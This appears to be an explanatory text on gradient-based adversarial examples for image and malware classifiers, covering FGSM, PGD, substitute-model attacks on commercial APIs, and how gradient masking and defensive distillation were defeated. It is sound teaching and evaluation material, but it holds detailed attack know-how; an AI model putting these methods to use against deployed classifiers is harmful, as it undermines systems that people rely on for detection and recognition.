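# Gradient-based adversarial examples and defences that only hide the gradient

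## Adversarial examples and the gradient that finds them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases are images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classified the second as a yield sign. Researchers have proposed defences against such inputs for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken most of them, often within months. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by computing a derivative called the gradient. A recurring cause of failure is that a defence interferes with this computation without removing the adversarial examples, so the researchers who propose it overestimate the model's robustness.

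### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image is represented as a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The weights of all the layers are the network's parameters. The last layer produces one unnormalised score per class, called a logit.

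The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The classifier picks the class with the largest probability. Researchers measure how wrong an answer is using a loss, most often the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.35 if the first class is correct and 3.35 if the third is.

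Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each parameter by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the network only makes predictions.

### What the attacker may change and know

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance, but to which the classifier assigns a label other than the true one. Without the limit on distance, the attacker could substitute a picture of something else.

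The limit on the distance is called the perturbation budget, ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The common budget ε = 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight brightness levels at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, a shift of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing just three values from 0 to 1 gives almost the same ℓ2 length, but each of those changes is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget.

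Real attackers don't have to stay within a limit set by either norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. They still defend the budgets because these make robustness well defined, and because a model that fails under a small ℓp budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and see the outputs, and Papernot and colleagues let their attacker see only the predicted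 label. Most of the defences in later chapters claim white-box robustness. This standard follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its workings are public. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but the reverse does not follow.

Defences are usually judged by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack has changed them within the budget. Ideally, this would be measured under the worst permitted change to each input, but that usually can't be computed exactly for networks of realistic size. An attack searches for that worst case instead. Any adversarial example it finds proves that the model fails on that input, but it can miss examples that exist. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. If 60% of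 inputs survive an attack, the true figure is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that estimate.

Blind search gives a very loose bound. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. An evaluator who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure, while an attacker who knows where to look needs only one trial.

### Two gradients of one loss

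An attacker searches for adversarial examples using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The trained model's parameters stay fixed during this search, whereas training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters and leaves the input unchanged.

The smallest case that shows both is a linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1. It computes a single score,

s = w·x + b,

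where w is a list of weights, one for each input value, and b is a constant. It answers +1 when s is positive. For an input whose true label is +1, the standard loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), which is near zero for a large positive score and grows as the score falls. Its derivative with respect to s is −σ(−s), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The score changes with w at the rate x and with x at the rate w, so the chain rule gives

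- derivative of the loss in w: −σ(−s) x
- derivative of the loss in x: −σ(−s) w

The two formulas differ only in the last letter, which is x in the gradient for the weights and w in the gradient for the input. Training lowers the loss by stepping against the weight gradient, which adds a small multiple of x to the weights. To raise the loss, the attacker steps along the input gradient and so subtracts a small multiple of w from the input.

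With w = (3, −2, 0.5), b = 0 and the input x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.7), the score is 0.95 and the classifier correctly outputs +1. The input gradient is about (−0.84, 0.56, −0.14). The attacker follows its signs, lowering the first and third values and raising the second. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the result is x′ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5), which scores −0.15, so the output flips to −1. There are eight ways to move all three values by the full 0.2, and only this one crosses the boundary. An image with 3,072 values has 2 to the power of 3,072 such patterns, but for a linear classifier the attacker can find the best one with a single gradient calculation.

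Knowing the parameters matters so much because the direction of attack on a linear classifier is the weight vector w, up to sign and scale. An attacker who knows w therefore knows the exact direction for every input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that ordinary linear classifiers have this weakness too, not only toy cases and deep networks.

In a neural network, the direction in which the loss increases fastest varies from input to input. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule one stage further than training requires, past the first layer's weights to the pixels. The resulting gradient gives the exact slope at the point x but only approximates the slope nearby, because the loss surface is curved. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step using this gradient, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes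 the gradient at each.

The factor σ(−s) changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. When the classifier is confident, the factor is very small, about two billionths at a score of 20. A computer with limited precision may then round the gradient to zero and lose the direction, and an attack whose step shrinks with the gradient may barely change the input.

### The first gradient attacks

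Attacks on learned filters predate deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites work from 2004 on evading linear spam filters. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to use gradient optimisation for such attacks.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting the keywords in each file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise counts. It stepped down the gradient of the detector's score for "malicious" and, whenever it exceeded the permitted number of additions, moved back to the edge of the allowed region. The data were 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with the alarm threshold set so that 0.5% of harmless files triggered it. Adding five to ten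 keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. Because that detector's gradient was the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the most heavily weighted keyword up to a cap and then went on to the next, as the formula above predicts. An attacker who didn't know the detector's parameters did almost as well by training a stand-in on 100 files labelled by the real detector.

Neural networks held up much better in the same test, and Biggio and colleagues saw that the appearance was misleading. For a network with one hidden layer they derived the input gradient as

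∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ,

where g is the output between 0 and 1, δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, and v and w are the weights into and out of the hidden layer. When the network is nearly certain, g(1 − g) is close to zero and the whole gradient goes with it. The descent stopped after a few steps for most files, or never started. The researchers then added a second term to the attack, which pulled each file towards regions crowded with harmless ones and so supplied a direction where the network's own gradient gave none. Evasion of the networks rose. The files that fooled them had been within reach all along.

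The other group studied image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x, in ℓ2 length, that would make a network assign x + r to a class of their choosing. They could not solve this exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the chosen class. They then searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. The method worked on every sample they tried, in every network. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a series of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels out of 255.

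Their comparison with random noise shows that the effect of these changes depends on their specific pattern as well as their size. On handwritten digits, adversarial distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits hard to read, reduced it only to 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples made for one network would fool others. Distortions built against one small network fooled a second network, which had a different size but the same training data, on 26.2% of inputs. They fooled a third, trained on separate data, on 5.9%. Random noise of the same size caused errors of 2% to 3%. When the researchers enlarged the distortions to a standard deviation of 0.1, the two networks' error rates were 98% and 43%. An attacker can therefore compute a gradient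 on one model and use the resulting examples against another, which matters when the second model's own gradient is useless.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model which "does not have useful gradients". Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar stored example. As the input changes, the label stays constant and then jumps, so an attacker has no slope to follow. Even so, adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original.

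For example, suppose a defender adds a step to the linear classifier from before that rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The input (0.4, 0.3, 0.7) is unchanged by the rounding and still scores 0.95. But rounding removes any tiny change to these values, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each one is exactly zero. A gradient attack therefore leaves the input unchanged and fails. The adversarial example (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) is also unchanged by the rounding and still scores −0.15. An attacker who ignores the rounding and takes the direction from w finds it immediately.

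This kind of rounding is common because engineers store networks at reduced precision to fit them on small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the resulting zero derivatives make such a network look resistant to simple gradient attacks, and that attackers get around this by computing the attack on a full-precision substitute.

Training alone can unintentionally mask a model's gradients by making them point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" only when the defence's design necessarily causes the masking. In either case, the attack fails although the masking doesn't reduce the set of inputs that fool the model.

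An evaluator can measure high robust accuracy on a model that has few adversarial examples inside the budget, or on one that has many but whose gradient doesn't lead the attack to them. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how they were applied, and that such errors are hard to catch. When an attack on a defended model fails, the evaluator still has to establish whether the model is robust or the search was faulty.

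## Attacking an undefended classifier with one step and with many

A failed attack is hard to interpret without knowing how the same attack performs on an undefended model. A single gradient step succeeds on most inputs against ordinary networks, and many small steps usually do better.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which follows from a straight-line approximation of the loss. Let g be the input gradient of the loss L at the image x. For a small change δ,

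L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

The attacker can't influence L(x), so the task is to make g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term involves only one input value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. The adversarial example is therefore

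x′ = x + ε sign(g),

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. The attack needs one pass of backpropagation.

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every input value by the full ε even when a confident network makes the gradient tiny. The only exception is an input value whose gradient entry is exactly zero, which stays unchanged because the sign of zero is zero.

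The best-known example uses GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, and a photograph of a panda. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the pictures and reports that the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, although a person sees no difference. The budget was ε = 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

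FGSM also worked on whole test sets. The table gives results from the same 2014 paper for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The last column is the average probability that the classifier gave to its wrong answers.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
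| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the altered digits because nearly all pixels in the original images are close to 0 or 1. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with a budget such as 8/255.

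The researchers also trained a linear classifier, for which FGSM is exact, to tell threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images and 99% of the FGSM versions.

### Many small changes that add up

Tiny changes to each input value can have a large total effect. For example, suppose a classifier takes 100 input values, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and a correctly classified input of class +1 has a score of 0.5. The attacker has a budget of ε = 0.1.

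The attacker lowers each input with a positive weight and raises each input with a negative weight. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A hundred changes reduce the score by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, which flips the label.

Now suppose the attacker still moves every input by 0.1 but picks each direction by tossing a coin. Each move raises or lowers the score by 0.01 with equal probability, so most of the moves cancel. The total change has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. To flip the label, the attacker would need a result at least five standard deviations below the average, which happens about once in 3.5 million attempts.

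With n inputs and weights of typical size m, the gradient's signs change the score by εmn, while random signs change it by about εm√n. Knowing the direction therefore makes the change larger by a factor of √n, which is 10 in this example and about 55 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. The budget ε doesn't shrink as n grows, so a larger image gives the attacker more small changes to add together.

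Experiments on real networks are consistent with this reasoning. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) describes attacks on ResNet50, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, that could change only a randomly chosen subset of the input values. When the subset was small, the attack had difficulty finding adversarial examples even with a large ε. Training with random noise also gives little protection against a directed attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a maxout network trained on digits with random changes of ±ε to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

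### Is linearity the cause?

The same paper uses this arithmetic to argue that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, and near-linear behaviour over thousands of inputs is enough for small changes to add up.

Some of the evidence comes from following one image along its FGSM direction as ε grows. The logits of a maxout network changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions and that the direction of the change matters more than its exact endpoint. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they assigned it the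 same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The radial basis function network in the table is far from linear, since each of its units responds only to inputs near one stored pattern. It made fewer errors than the others and had almost no confidence in the errors it did make, although such networks also generalise poorly to ordinary images.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the explanation. They found the formal argument unconvincing and showed that some linear classifiers don't have adversarial examples in this sense. They also argued that when linear classifiers do have adversarial examples, these differ from the ones that affect deep networks.

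A second objection is that the straight-line approximation may be inaccurate. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If the explanation required a single linear region around each image, the path from the image to its FGSM example should stay inside that region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path crosses many regions, and more than a path in a random direction does. The researchers concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. However, the number of regions alone doesn't show how badly the approximation fails, because the slope may change only slightly from one region to the next.

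In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found a clearer departure from linearity. Some of their adversarial changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, and would have lowered the loss if it were linear. Successful changes also matched the original gradient less closely as the budget grew. Linearity therefore explains why a single step fools so many networks, but it doesn't account for all adversarial examples, and an attack that relies on it will miss some.

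### Many steps instead of one

FGSM goes wrong when the loss curves between the original input and the edge of the budget. Take a single input value that the attacker may change by δ, anywhere from −1 to 1, and suppose that the loss changes by

δ − 1.5δ².

The slope is 1 − 3δ, which equals 1 at the starting point δ = 0. FGSM therefore takes a full step to δ = 1, where the formula gives −0.5. The loss is now lower than at the start, so the attack has made the correct answer more likely.

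An attacker who takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the slope after each one goes to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.4 the slope is −0.2, so the next step returns to 0.3, where the slope is positive again. The attack then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4, where the loss has risen by 0.165 and 0.16. The maximum rise is 0.167, at δ = 1/3. Both attacks used a correct gradient, but FGSM took a step far beyond the range in which that gradient described the loss.

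Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied this idea to images and called it the basic iterative method. They changed every pixel value by one brightness level out of 255 per step, then clipped the values so that none differed from the original by more than ε. As a rule of thumb, they set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps when ε is 8 levels and 20 when it is 16. This was meant to let the attack reach the ε limit with a reasonable amount of computation.

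Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3 as the undefended classifier. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy with a budget (ε) of only 2 levels. Larger budgets had almost no further effect until ε reached 32. Beyond that, accuracy slowly fell towards zero, but by then the changes were ruining the images for people too. The iterative method produced better adversarial images for budgets below 48. A targeted version, which steered each image towards the class the classifier considered least likely, caused it to misclassify most images even with a fairly small budget. FGSM's long plateau is what one would expect if large single steps often overshoot, although Kurakin and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately.

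Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random starting point to this procedure. With an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every value of the original input x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region, by moving any value that lies more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value. For images, also keep every value between 0 and 1.
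5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from a new random point, as often as the computing budget allows, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs produces a wrong label.

In symbols, one update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇L(xᵗ))),

where Π is the projection and ∇L(xᵗ) is the input gradient at the current point. If a pixel started at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the pixel now stands at 0.525, a step of 0.01 takes it to 0.535 and the projection returns it to 0.53. The method climbs the loss despite its name, which comes from treating the attack as descent on the negative of the loss.

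On the 100-input linear classifier, PGD does no better than FGSM because the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so every run that takes enough steps ends at the same point. On curved losses, both the small steps and the random start matter. If the loss in the one-value example had a second, higher peak near δ = −0.8, a run starting at zero would not reach it because the slope there leads the other way, but a run starting at −0.7 probably would.

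PGD is now the usual first test of a defence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its type. Athalye and colleagues used PGD for ℓ∞ budgets and another iterative method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, for ℓ2 budgets, and remarked that which optimiser is used matters far less than whether the attack iterates. The settings have changed little. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' hardest test took 20 steps of 2 brightness levels each, a quarter of the total budget of 8. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the same number of steps and ratio of step size to budget, with three random starts per image.

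PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its settings are poor. This happened in experiments on cybersecurity classifiers that take tables of numbers as input, and a reviewer objected that a refinement of FGSM should not perform worse than FGSM. The follow-up, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), varied the step size and found that steps of 0.01 were too small. PGD grew stronger as the steps grew, and it overtook FGSM once they reached about 0.05. The researchers attribute the effect to the way they had scaled their tables, but small steps limit PGD on any data. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, even when the budget is larger, while FGSM always uses the whole budget.

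### What many random starts find

A neural network's loss has many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers the loss. PGD stops climbing near one of them, and the attacker can't tell whether there is a much higher one elsewhere within the perturbation budget. If results varied widely between random starts, the measured robust accuracy would depend largely on which starts were drawn.

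Mądry and colleagues examined this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 20 PGD runs around the same image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values after a few steps. They then started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples. For each example, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist PGD, though the losses were much lower on the resistant networks.

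The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. The changes that led to them were almost at right angles to one another. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. So an image has many separate adversarial examples of about the same strength, and PGD can reach one from nearly anywhere.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on input gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist. Even 100,000 starts cover very little of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the experiment shows only that such maxima are hard to reach by following gradients from random points.

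Similar losses also don't guarantee the same label. If an input lies near the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can turn a failed attack into a successful one. On an MNIST network trained to resist PGD, one run of 40 steps per image left an accuracy of 93.2%. Twenty such runs per image lowered it to 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts raised PGD's success rate on every dataset tested, but the ranking of the models it compared stayed the same. A few restarts therefore improve the estimate of robustness, but they rarely change it much as long as the gradient is informative.

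### The same classifier with rounded inputs

A defender now gives the 100-input classifier the same rounding step as the three-input classifier in the previous chapter, which rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. If the original inputs are all multiples of 0.1 between 0.1 and 0.9, the rounding doesn't change them, and the score is still 0.5.

As before, the rounding makes every entry of the gradient zero. FGSM therefore returns the original input, and an evaluator who relied on FGSM would record this input as robust.

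PGD also fails, even with restarts. The random start shifts each input by up to 0.1. Rounding then returns about half the inputs to their original values and leaves a quarter 0.1 higher and a quarter 0.1 lower. The gradient at this new point is also zero, so PGD never moves from it. Over many starts, the score averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the decision boundary is seven standard deviations away. Fewer than one start in a trillion would cross it by chance.

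Using the loss function from the three-input example, the original input has a loss of 0.47. A hundred thousand starts would give losses clustered around 0.47, almost certainly with none above 0.65. An evaluator could easily mistake this for what Mądry and colleagues observed, where many starts reached similar losses without outliers. But the loss in their runs rose before levelling off, and here it doesn't rise in any run.

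The adversarial example has a loss of 0.97, and the attacker can find it in one step. The attacker makes a copy of the classifier without the rounding, computes the gradient on the copy and moves every input by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is exactly one rounding interval, so the rounding preserves the whole change. The defended classifier computes a score of −0.5 and gives the wrong label.

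The copy works because the rounded input stays close to the original. Athalye and colleagues use this property against any preprocessing step whose output resembles its input. They run the real step forwards but compute the gradient as though the step had left the input unchanged. This is the simplest case of their method for non-differentiable defences, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

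The rounding removed the direction that the attacker needed, but the adversarial example still exists. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) makes the same point with a different example. Switching a classifier from outputting probabilities to outputting only the most likely label removes the gradient, but it doesn't change which images the classifier labels as cats.

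An attacker who can't copy the defended model can train a substitute. Papernot and colleagues tried this on digit classifiers they had built with Amazon's and Google's commercial services, using only the labels the services returned. They sent 800 queries to each, trained a logistic regression model on the answers and ran FGSM on that model with ε = 0.3. The Amazon classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the resulting images and the Google classifier 88.94%.

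Rounding can sometimes actually remove adversarial examples. Suppose an input to the 100-input classifier has a score of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Without rounding, a budget of 0.04 is enough to flip the label, because the score can fall by 0.4. With rounding, the classifier is robust to every change within that budget, because none reaches the halfway point between two multiples of 0.1. Similarly, Goodfellow notes in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change to the panda picture was too small to alter its 8-bit version, so it existed only in the more precise numbers that the network received. Larger changes can remain effective after much rougher treatment. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that the classifier still got many of them wrong.

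With a budget of 0.1, an attack can also make the rounded classifier misclassify the input with score 0.3. FGSM leaves that input unchanged under both budgets because the gradient there is zero. The attack through the unrounded copy fails with a budget of 0.04 but succeeds with 0.1.

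## Gradients that round to zero in defensive distillation and in ballot readers

In the previous chapter, a defender removed the gradient by rounding the input. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so they also round as they calculate, and this rounding alone can make the gradient of a very confident network zero. Defensive distillation, proposed in 2015, seemed to stop nearly all attacks largely for this reason. A decade later, researchers found the same fault in undefended networks they had trained to read marked ballots.

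### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images with its class probabilities, and a smaller network learns from those labels. Probabilities carry more information than a single class name. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", from which the smaller network can learn that the two digits look alike.

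In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used the procedure as a defence and kept both networks the same size. They hoped the softer labels would stop the second network from overfitting its training images, so that its output would change less when an attacker altered the input.

The procedure adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax function:

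pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where the z are the logits. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. At T = 100, the logits 2, 1 and −1 from the first chapter give probabilities of 0.338, 0.334 and 0.328 instead of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image at that temperature.
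3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The researchers tested distillation against a saliency map attack, which uses derivatives to find the few pixels that matter most for a chosen wrong class and sets them to an extreme value. They took 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to get every image misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values. At T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4%.

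The temperature caused almost all of this. With distillation at T = 1, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST and 92.78% on CIFAR-10.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that the attack used. The mean size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on the undistilled network, and for 7,908 on the network distilled at T = 100. They concluded that distillation had made the network smoother and saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to adapt to it.

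### Why the gradient vanished

Their argument for smoothness was that raising T makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, but this assumes that the logits stay the same, and training makes them about a hundred times larger at T = 100. To output 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 at that temperature, a network needs logits of 200, 100 and −100. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed the increase by adding up the absolute values of each image's logits. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

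When the temperature returns to 1, the large logits remain. Suppose there are only two classes, and the correct class's logit is 200 higher than the other's. At T = 100, this lead gives the correct class a probability of about 88%. At T = 1, the wrong class has a probability of e^(−200), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the wrong class's probability as 0 and the correct class's as 1.

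At T = 1, the input gradient of the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

∇L = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇zᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ∇zᵢ is the gradient of logit i with respect to the input. In this example the two brackets are 1 − 1 and 0 − 0. The computed gradient is therefore exactly zero, however strongly the logits respond to the input, and even FGSM fails.

In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient disappears in two stages. Once the lead passes about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to 1 and its term in the sum becomes zero. The other term rounds to zero when the lead reaches about 104. Some processors save time by treating any number below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ as zero, which lowers that limit to about 87.

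An attacker who knows T can prevent the rounding by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. This doesn't change which class has the largest logit. Carlini and Wagner made this change to the saliency map attack, along with two smaller ones, and reached their chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. The attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distillation.

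Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also works against FGSM. Rounding explains why FGSM fails at first, but Carlini and Wagner noted that FGSM still fails after the division by T, and they could not explain why.

### Attacking through a substitute

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradient by using a substitute model's gradient instead. Four of the five researchers who proposed defensive distillation also worked on the substitute-model attack that fooled Amazon's and Google's digit classifiers.

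The main difficulty is choosing what to ask the target. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but substitutes trained on the answers did not learn to imitate the target. They developed the following method instead:

1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train the substitute on these labels.
3. For each image, compute the derivative of the substitute's output for the class that the target assigned. Move every pixel a small step in the direction of the derivative's sign.
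4. Add the shifted images to the set, ask the target to label them and train the substitute again.

The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, which helps the substitute learn the target's decision boundaries from relatively few queries. A network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for customers online, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples the researchers computed on their substitute.

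Defensive distillation doesn't interfere with any of these steps. The attacker needs only the target's labels, which are the same at every temperature, and the substitute is an ordinary network with a usable gradient. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that distillation failed against this attack because of gradient masking. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up by some of the original researchers, acknowledges that attackers can evade the defence. It proposes a variant that adds a measure of the network's uncertainty and an extra class for adversarial inputs.

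### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went on to develop an attack that doesn't use the softmax at all. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget, whereas this attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a target class t. Its ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where

f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − zₜ(x′), −κ ).

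The first term is the squared ℓ2 length of the change δ. f measures how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit. If the target's logit is 200 below, then f = 200. The derivative of f is 1 with respect to the largest other logit and −1 with respect to the target's, and neither shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

The constant c sets the balance between fooling the network and keeping the change small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying 20 values for each image and running up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value.

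The constant κ controls the confidence of the wrong answer. The function f falls until the target logit exceeds the largest other logit by κ, so it stops when the two are equal if κ = 0 and when the target is 20 higher if κ = 20.

The attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the values inside the objective would create flat regions where the derivative is zero, so the attack could remove the gradient it needs. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w.

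Using logits also helped on undistilled networks. In a comparison of seven choices for f, attacks on MNIST with random target classes succeeded 44% of the time when f used the difference between two probabilities, and every time when it used the difference between the corresponding logits.

The original saliency map attack fails on distilled networks even though it uses logits. It gives equal weight to changes in every wrong class's logit, including the logits of classes with almost no chance of being chosen. Distillation enlarges these irrelevant changes along with the rest, so the attack rejects useful pixels.

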